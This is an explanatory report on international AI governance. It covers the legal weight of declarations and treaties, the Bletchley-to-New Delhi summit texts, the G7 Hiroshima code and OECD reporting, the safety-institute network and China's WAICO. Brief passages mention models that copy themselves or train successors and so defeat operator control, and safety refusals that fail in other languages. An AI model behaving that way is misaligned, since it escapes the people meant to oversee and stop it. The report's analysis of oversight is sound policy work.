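# Calls for an international body to supervise AI under human control: the declarations of 2023, their successors and the bodies they would copy

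## What a declaration can bind and what a supervisory body does

Since 2023 governments have endorsed a series of texts about keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and under human control. Some leaders have also asked for an international body to supervise the technology, often citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

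The sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" comes from the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders and ministers had signed when it appeared on 21 September 2026. Most of the 2023 texts are weaker and create no supervisory body.

### Whom each kind of text binds

A political declaration is a text that governments publicly endorse without binding themselves in law. International lawyers are still working out how to describe such texts. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, provisionally adopted a definition. The committee's chair presented it on 5 June in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). It covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that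 "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether a text falls in this class depends on the participants' shared intention, much more than on its title. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, although diplomats often use that label for papers they regard as non-binding. A clause declaring the text non-binding normally settles the question, but it might not if the text also allowed disputes to go to a court.

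A government that breaks a declaration owes nobody a legal remedy, though other governments can complain or point out that it signed. The declaration may still have some legal effect, since Fife notes that a non-binding agreement can help show how states understand an existing treaty and can have force inside a participant's own legal system. The September 2026 call consists mostly of requests to companies, governments and UN members, so it contains few promises that a signatory could break.

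Resolutions of the UN General Assembly involve more states. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, and they adopt most resolutions without a vote, after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. But under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says these carry political and moral weight because every state has a seat. Ignoring one has much the same consequences for a state as ignoring a declaration.

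The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, and a member two years behind on its payments loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. It can also create new organs under Article 22. Two-thirds of the members could therefore set up an AI office and make the rest help pay for it, but they could not force any government to open a data centre to the office's staff.

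The Security Council can bind every UN member under Article 25 of the UN Charter. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, concludes that it can do so without invoking Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace. Economic sanctions, however, fall under Chapter VII, and the Council must first find that there is a threat to the peace or a breach of it. Any substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

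Voluntary codes are written for companies. In July 2023 the Biden administration agreed on "voluntary safeguards" with seven leading AI firms, including security testing and monitoring for bias and privacy risks. The Carnegie Endowment compares these with the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies and carries fines. A company that breaks a promise made in a code may lose customers or goodwill. A national authority might also pursue it for misleading the public, but it would do so under consumer law, using the code only as evidence.

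A treaty legally binds the states that join it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires them to carry it out in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Under the convention, states that don't join have no obligations unless they consent. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would therefore not cover most of the leading developers if the United States and China stayed out.

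Under the Vienna Convention, a party commits a "material" breach if it repudiates a treaty without a lawful ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among everyone. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty towards the offender. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend its own performance. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this last case, and a pact to hold back the training of dangerous models would probably be another. These remedies release the injured states from their promises, which does little for states that wanted everyone to keep them. Negotiators who want inspections or penalties have to write them into the treaty.

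Treaties are also slow. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. A state usually signs a treaty first and consents to be bound when it later ratifies. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, and the list gave no date of entry into force, so after two years nobody yet had a legal duty to carry the convention out.

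Even in force, the convention would not create an international inspector. Each party has to establish its own independent oversight mechanism, and a conference of the parties follows up. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also have some choice in how they deal with private companies. The European Union declared that it would use its AI Act, Norway that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, and Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures".

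### Three meanings of human control

In general terms, human control is the ability of people to direct an AI system, to refuse or reverse what it does, and to stop it. That leaves open which people. Officials and engineers use the phrase for at least three arrangements:

- *Operator control*: the person running a system can interrupt it and take over.
- *Developer review*: an institution examines the company that built the system, before or after release. This is a form of human oversight, which may or may not include the power to stop anything.
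- *Reserved decisions*: a state rules that a person must make certain choices, whatever the machine recommends.

Specialists already distinguish between some of these. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles in its companion report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

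A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A regional electricity company lets a model run its grid. The model forecasts demand, starts and stops generators, and chooses which districts lose power in a shortage.

Suppose the control room has a switch that returns the grid to manual operation within seconds, and the staff practise using it. The operators then have good control. But nobody outside the developer has ever examined the model, so nobody knows that it misjudges demand in one rare kind of cold spell, and the operators will find out only when the power fails. The model also still chooses which districts lose power, and many citizens would want an elected official to answer for that choice.

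In a version of this case without the switch, the company has dismissed its manual dispatchers and the model acts faster than the remaining staff can follow, so the people in the control room can only watch. Developer review is in good order, however, because a national regulator tested the model for months before it went live and still reads the developer's incident reports.

Or suppose parliament has decided that only the energy minister may cut off a hospital's power. The model drafts the order, and the minister has four minutes to decide whether to sign it, with only a single forecast from the same model to go on. No regulator has examined the model, and nobody can interrupt what it does with the rest of the grid. This version may be the most deceptive of the three, because the signature looks like control even though the minister has almost no basis for refusing.

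Each arrangement also needs a different check. An inspector can test a stop switch with a drill on site. To review a developer, the inspector needs access to the model, the test records and the engineers. For a reserved decision, the inspector would read the law, then the logs, to see who decided and on what information. A government could pass just one of these checks and still report that its AI was under human control. The September 2026 phrase "direction, oversight and control" is broad enough to cover all three meanings, and the signatories did not define it.

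### The tasks an international body could have

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos mapped 47 proposals across seven functions in 2023. Also in 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed four separate bodies, and the Carnegie Endowment later grouped the work under four headings of its own. The lists overlap a good deal. Joint research appears on some of them and can count partly as science and partly as a shared benefit. That leaves six tasks, whose requirements differ roughly as follows.

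| Task | Legal power | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A mandate from a group of states; an Assembly resolution is enough | Part-time scientists, a small secretariat | Published research, plus whatever companies volunteer |
| Set standards | Authority to adopt texts; a treaty or national law to make them binding | Engineers and lawyers in technical committees | Knowledge of how developers test and secure models |
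| Verify | Consent by treaty, or contracts with developers; national law that admits inspectors | Full-time inspectors and model testers, some with security clearance | Models, test records, data centres, employees |
| Convene states | A standing right to call a meeting on an agreed trigger | A small secretariat, always on duty | Prompt incident reports and test results |
| Enforce | Penalties in a treaty, or a Security Council decision | Investigators, lawyers, a panel to hear the accused state | Verified findings |
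| Share benefits | Power to raise and spend money; licences from the owners of the technology | Fund managers, trainers, engineers | Computing power, models, contacts in poorer countries |

Assessing the science is the easiest place to start, but a panel without rights of access depends on developers' willingness to share information. Private corporations develop most advanced systems, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that they share too little about them. Standards are also fairly easy to agree on as long as they stay voluntary.

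The hardest step is verification, in which an outside party checks that a state or company is doing what it promised. A state has to agree to it, and the models and records that an inspector needs to see belong mostly to companies, which answer to national law. A treaty alone can therefore let an inspector into the country, but access to a company's models and records also requires a domestic statute, unless the company agrees to provide it.

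Two other tasks depend on this one. Some proposals would have states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that they have agreed in advance should trigger action. They can call that meeting only if someone has measured the model and reported the result honestly. Enforcement also depends on a trustworthy finding, because without one a penalty would rest only on one government's accusation against another. Penalties could range from publishing the finding, to loss of votes or technical help, to trade restrictions.

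Strictly speaking, a supervisory body sets rules for others, checks whether they follow them, and acts or reports when they do not. Scientific panels, forums for ministers and funds for poorer countries may be useful, but they do not supervise in this sense. Calling all of them "oversight" causes much of the confusion in this debate.

In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single body had faded and expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. It argued that different tasks suit different members, and that a patchwork can begin work without waiting years for treaties. It conceded that a patchwork leaves gaps and lets a dissatisfied government look for a friendlier forum. The idea of a single body has since returned to the discussion. The September 2026 call is for UN members to explore an institution for three of the six tasks (standards, verification and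 convening), and it does not mention penalties. Governments will probably keep the decisive say under any arrangement. Natorski finds that in the non-binding AI agreements so far, states have kept control of the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation, even where companies and civil society take part.

### Four questions for each case

A reader can compare very different declarations and institutions by asking the same things of each.

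1. Who signed? For a treaty, the list of states that have ratified matters more than the list of signatories. For any text on frontier AI, the absence of a country with leading developers may matter more than twenty names.
2. What did the signatories write about human control? They may mean operator control, developer review or reserved decisions, and some texts ask only that AI be "safe" or "human-centred", which need not involve any of the three.
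3. Who checks? It could be the developer itself, a national authority such as an AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced models), or an outsider with a right of entry. Often it is nobody.
4. What follows a breach? The range runs from silence through public criticism and lost privileges to sanctions. Where the text has no answer, the default is whatever general international law provides, and for a political declaration that is close to nothing.

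## The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct of 2023

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. A few days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Neither text gave anyone a right to inspect an AI company, but they led to a public reporting scheme, three more summits and a network of government institutes that study how to test models.

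### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The UK government publishes the official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on its website, with a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024. Four phrases in the declaration relate to human control.

In the opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the countries affirm that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They don't define "human-centric", which diplomats generally use to mean that AI should serve people's interests and respect their rights. That meaning concerns results, so a system that nobody could stop might still count as human-centric if people benefited from it.

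The Bletchley Declaration mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in a list of ten topics that also includes ethics, bias mitigation and privacy. The countries welcome the recognition that all of these need attention. They do not specify who should oversee whom, or what kind of oversight would be inappropriate.

The most substantial passage of the Bletchley Declaration concerns unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers and users had in mind. The declaration names these issues alongside deliberate misuse as a source of substantial risk. It says that developers do not fully understand what frontier models can do, so they cannot easily predict it, and that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is close to the worry behind operator control, that a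 person at the controls may be unable to make the machine stop. But the declaration treats it as a risk to study and does not require that anyone be able to interrupt a model.

The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The countries only "encourage" everyone involved to be open, to a degree that suits the context, about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The call for testing is advice, and no signatory promised to act if a developer ignored it.

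The governments' promises to each other are no firmer. They "resolve" to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue. A government could probably honour all of this by sending officials to meetings. The declaration allows national policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it refers five times to "existing" forums and other initiatives as the place for the work. It does not propose a new organisation, let alone one with inspectors.

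The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the next day's discussion of testing between a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China did not take part. The participants acknowledged that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" for themselves in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, subject to local law. They also "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in public testing and to share results where they can do so safely.

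The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model by a given date or to hold back a release that fails testing. Its one concrete result was that the British government launched an AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

Opinion at the time was favourable, with conditions. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the declaration as a "landmark agreement". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who headed a Cambridge research programme on AI risk, wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the breadth of agreement, from Kenya to the United States to China, was "tremendously heartening". He added that the test would be whether the countries went on to cooperate on concrete governance, and he hoped that the next summit would produce a consensus on international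 standards and monitoring.

### What the G7 asked of developers

The G7 had begun its work on generative AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. For companies, this work produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions that governments "call on" developers to take. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse, share information about incidents, and protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. They should also publish reports on what their systems can and can't do, and set out their own policies for managing risk. The other actions cover watermarking, technical standards, copyright, safety research and the use of AI against climate change and disease.

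The code is more detailed than the Bletchley text. Its first action lists seven kinds of risk for testers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". One entry covers "self-replicating" models, which make copies of themselves, and models that train other models.

This is the most important line in the code for human control. Switching off a model in one data centre does little once the model has copied itself to others, and if a model trains its successors, people may no longer decide what the next system is like. Such behaviour could defeat operator control altogether, but the G7 asked companies only to "devote attention" to the risk "as appropriate". The code does not define self-replication, provide a test for it or set a capability threshold at which a company should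 stop, so a company that found the behaviour would have to decide for itself what to do next.

One sentence in the code reads like a prohibition: organisations "should not" develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, among other harms. The companies judge for themselves whether a risk is substantial. The code recommends a mix of internal and independent testing, but the company would choose the outside testers and decide what they see. The code does not contain the words "human oversight" or "human control".

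The G7 governments presented the code as a stopgap while they developed "more enduring" rules. They also promised to draw up proposals for monitoring tools that would help companies "stay accountable", and this promise, unlike most of what governments wrote in 2023, had results that can be counted.

### Who reports under the Hiroshima code, and who checks

At the G7's request, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, built a reporting scheme around the eleven actions. The G7 committed to monitoring in March 2024, the OECD ran a pilot that summer, and the scheme opened in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). A company answers 39 questions about how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers under the company's name.

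The OECD's public list showed 25 reports for 2025 and another 35 between 2 October and 19 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did a Korean preparatory school and several large Japanese firms, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Ten of the 2026 reports, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP, came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in 2025. Meta and xAI are not on the list. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had not reported by 19 November, although it was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to do so when the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May.

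No Chinese developer appears either, possibly because of the rules. According to Bogen and colleagues, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. This seems to exclude Chinese companies, although their government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and the answers tended to be yes, with little explanation of how. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they rarely gave error rates or scores. Most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. The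 developers of the largest models could have supplied the most detail, yet some mainly pointed to policy documents they had published elsewhere. Readers probably could not learn from these reports whether a given model can copy itself.

Nobody checks the answers. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that its recognition of participants does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that participants "strongly object" even to a ranking of the reports, on the ground that it would punish honest companies and put others off. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits to a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But the objection would be much weaker if outsiders could verify the answers, because hiding a weakness would then be risky too.

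The scheme is still useful. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report made their legal, technical and executive staff sort out who was responsible for what. Business customers can look up how a supplier handles incidents. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post that does not necessarily give the OECD's official view, calls the reporting a "quiet but significant revolution". That is generous for a scheme that leaves its claims unverified, but climate reporting suggests how it could become one. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that companies first disclosed emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then used a common framework, and in some countries were eventually required by law to report. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

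Saeri and colleagues put AI reporting at the start of that path and call the Hiroshima scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They reviewed public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, which is roughly what the Bletchley signatories meant by issues of control. The sample excludes unlisted developers, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, the gap is wide, and it suggests that companies reporting voluntarily will disclose least about misalignment, the risk that matters most for human control.

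Some of the governments behind the Hiroshima AI Process are also impatient. The process has a Friends Group of more than 50 countries. When the group met in Japan in March 2026, a Norwegian state secretary told the others that "principles without implementation are decoration" (Ingul, 2026, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*).

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Three further summits followed Bletchley Park. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that China did not endorse it but signed again the following year. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a different document from the Paris Call of November 2026. The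 Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union backed the statement, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Both returned to endorse the declaration that the AI Impact Summit adopted in New Delhi in February 2026. An official copy lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts range from 88 in the first press reports to 91 on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, presumably because some endorsers joined late.

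The wording changed along the way.

| Summit text | Endorsers | Words on people's role | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "human-centric", "appropriate human oversight", "issues of control" | Misuse, loss of control, "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "human-centric" | A "broad range of risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and various organisations | "human-centric" | Mainly risks to "information integrity" |
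| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | AI should "serve humanity" | "Potential security aspects" |

Human oversight and issues of control had thus disappeared from the main text within seven months. Seoul is a partial exception to the trend, because the governments there did more about safety than their declaration suggests. They backed efforts to create national safety institutes and other national institutions "including supervisory bodies", the only mention of supervisors in the series. They also annexed a statement on joint safety science and obtained promises from companies that went further than anything in the Hiroshima code.

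Sixteen companies made these promises at the summit, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, and the number later rose to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the terms. Each company would assess its models for severe risks, publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if it reached one. If it could not bring the risk back down, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company that kept this promise would have full control over its own technology, but it alone would judge whether the threshold had been crossed.

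The Paris statement has only one short paragraph on safety, in which the participants commended the earlier summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and the gap between rich and poor countries. The words "safety", "risk" and "oversight" no longer appear in the New Delhi declaration. It uses "voluntary" ten times, to describe a charter, several platforms and various sets of principles, most of which the countries only "take note of".

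The companies' pledges changed in the same direction. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at New Delhi agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages that developers have neglected. The language testing has some bearing on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. But neither pledge mentions a threshold or a halt. At the same summit, an American official rejected centralised oversight of AI.

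The two powers with the leading developers both endorsed the Bletchley text, only one of them endorsed each of the Seoul and Paris texts, and both then endorsed a fourth declaration that required almost nothing of them. This pattern is consistent with governments giving up safety commitments to gain signatures, but four summits are too few to establish that, and each host also set its own agenda. India, the first host from the developing world, had good reasons to care more about access to computing power than about thresholds for models that its companies were not building.

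### The network of institutes

The joint statement on safety science at Seoul produced the most durable institution of the series. The governments there spoke of sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests together. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, public bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks and suggest remedies, and it claims no power over developers.

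In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as the network's coordinator. The trade news service MLex reported in its headline that the network had been renamed "without 'safety'". Britain's own institute had by then become the AI Security Institute (AISI).

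An early joint project of the network, which has since changed its name, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders and six other members as participants, but not the United States. Later the network turned to testing methods, and in February 2026 it published the points on which its members agreed. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST, shows that the United States was still taking part.

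AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains the agreement that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and take account of different languages and cultures. They should also choose deliberately between measuring a model at its best and measuring it as people ordinarily use it. This choice matters a great deal for any future agreement between states. If one institute works to get the best performance out of a model and another asks it only once, they can disagree about whether the same model has crossed a threshold.

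The members left open some questions that bear directly on human control. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than just the model inside it. They had also not agreed how much to publish, since a full account of a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce it.

In July 2026 the network completed its first formal guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and met in Seoul. The guidance is for independent evaluators, and according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) it covers how to choose tests, compare results fairly and draw out a model's full ability. The members plan to address agents next. Guidance is most urgent for agents because an operator has far fewer chances to step in when a system acts for hours at a time than when a chatbot waits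 for the next question.

The network mainly sets standards, which is one of the tasks an international body could have, and these standards are voluntary. Membership gives an institute no right to enter a company or demand a model.

### Whether the gains were real

Defenders of the process say that governments first needed a shared language and people who can test models, and that rules could follow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took roughly this view of New Delhi. Nolan quotes him as saying it was "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments at all, and that he hoped these would lead to binding agreements. In the same article, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objects that delegates discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but left it out of the official outcome. Some policymakers told Nolan that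 the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

The critics have the better case on shared language. In 2023, governments including the United States and China wrote that AI could cause catastrophic harm and slip out of control, but later summit texts did not build on that statement. At the end of 2026, a delegate looking for agreed language on loss of control in this summit series would still have to cite the Bletchley Declaration.

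The defenders can point to more progress on testing. Britain opened the first public institute for testing AI in November 2023. A year later, ten members had formed a network, which has continued through a change of name and a change of government in Washington. The network is now writing down the methods an inspector would need to check a model, although the removal of "safety" from its name may have been a political retreat. The weak point is a gap left by the promises made in Seoul. Governments there expected the institutes to share information about models' risks and to monitor incidents, but the 2026 guidance is about how to run tests.

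By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published a safety framework, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of the summits. But eight of the twenty companies that had promised one at Seoul, including all three Chinese signatories, had not delivered it, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out, and they faced no consequences.

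Many of the frameworks that did appear were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria and found a median of 18 per cent. Only three companies committed to publishing risk assessments on an ongoing basis. The low scores mean that an outsider could seldom tell from a framework what would make the company stop, though the criteria are demanding and a low score does not prove that a company behaves recklessly.

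By summer 2026 the leading developers had written fuller versions of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It still finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth", as some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. If the link is right, the summits gave companies the idea of a framework, but national and European law did more than the pledge to make them take it seriously.

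Ó hÉigeartaigh called in 2023 for international standards and monitoring. The standards now exist in part, as advice on how to test. The monitoring takes the form of OECD reports that companies write about themselves. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but is largely absent from both efforts, with no institute in the network and no developer on the OECD's list.

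## China's 2023 initiative and its proposed world organisation

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum of countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for financing infrastructure abroad. The AI initiative uses firmer language on human control than the Bletchley Declaration or the G7 code. It led to a July 2026 agreement, signed by China and 28 other states, to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is meant to help its members obtain and use AI, and it has no inspectors.

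### What China proposed in 2023

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven recommendations. The fifth has the strongest wording on control. In it, China asks "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China also asks them to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

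The same recommendation calls for testing based on levels of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories. China does not define the levels or say who would do the testing. It also does not say what should happen to a system at the highest level, so it is unclear whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

China wants every country to have "equal rights" to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". "Social system" is the usual diplomatic phrase for a country's form of government, so the principle covers one-party states as much as democracies. China also wants developers to share knowledge and make AI available to the public on open-source terms.

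China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The initiative names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese diplomats usually describe such restrictions in these terms.

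The initiative devotes one recommendation to sovereignty. It calls on anyone who supplies AI to another country to obey that country's laws, and it opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other states' internal affairs. The requirement to obey local laws protects small countries that buy their AI from abroad. It also suits governments that censor chatbots, because foreign suppliers would have to comply.

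Finally, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The governments that met at Bletchley Park two weeks later did not agree to anything like that. But China committed itself only to discussions and did not mention inspection, penalties or money. It also asks for decisions by consensus, a "gradual approach" and full respect for differences between national policies. An institution run that way could not inspect much, since any member that did not want to be inspected could block the rules.

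### Who has endorsed it

The initiative is China's proposal alone. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Any member state can circulate a document this way without a vote.

Chinese officials soon claimed wide support. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, they spoke of "positive responses" and of many countries eager to work with China on AI, which does not show that those countries endorsed the initiative's text. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group whose members include China, Russia and India, adopted a statement on AI in September 2025. According to the summary in GMT8 Press' *Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2025), the leaders backed a core role for the UN, probably the least controversial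 part of China's position.

The best available measure of support for the initiative is therefore the list of states that joined the organisation. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the states that joined signed a different document, and some may have wanted the training and technology more than the principles.

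### Human control by whom?

The words "always" and "ensure" are stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration or the G7 code. But China, like the G7, puts the responsibility on the developer. Neither asks that operators be able to stop a running system or that any decision be reserved for a person. China wants AI that people can review and trace, which would make developer review easier, and it calls for a "review and regulatory system" for ethics. Because China emphasises sovereignty, the reviewers would presumably be national officials. Chinese and American regulators would then each examine their own country's models, and no outside body would compare their findings.

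The initiative covers governments' own use of AI in less detail. China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Its objection to manipulating public opinion is in the recommendation on sovereignty, which is mostly about what one state does to another. The recommendations on privacy and discrimination are general and could apply to public bodies, but China does not mention police surveillance, courts or welfare offices. A government could follow every recommendation on human control and still use AI to monitor its population, because its officials would be the humans in control.

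The Council of Europe's convention is the obvious Western comparison, because it covers the use of AI by public authorities and ties it to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has large gaps too. It leaves out national defence and, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* notes, allows exceptions for national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in general use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. The convention is therefore weakest on research and development, the stage where China wants human control, while its main subject, the conduct of the state, is where China has least to offer. A country that accepted both the convention and China's initiative would still have no outside inspector in its laboratories or security services.

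### From the initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The agreement was signed on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

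WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as running alongside the UN's own work on AI. This departs from the 2023 initiative, in which China wanted a new institution to be discussed within the UN. China says WAICO will help the UN play a better role.

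Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. By November the total had reached 38.

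The most detailed account of the founding agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, who goes through it article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and has six functions:

- match members that need AI with members that can supply it
- help members build the skills and infrastructure to use AI
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
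- support joint research and open-source development
- promote global governance in step with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

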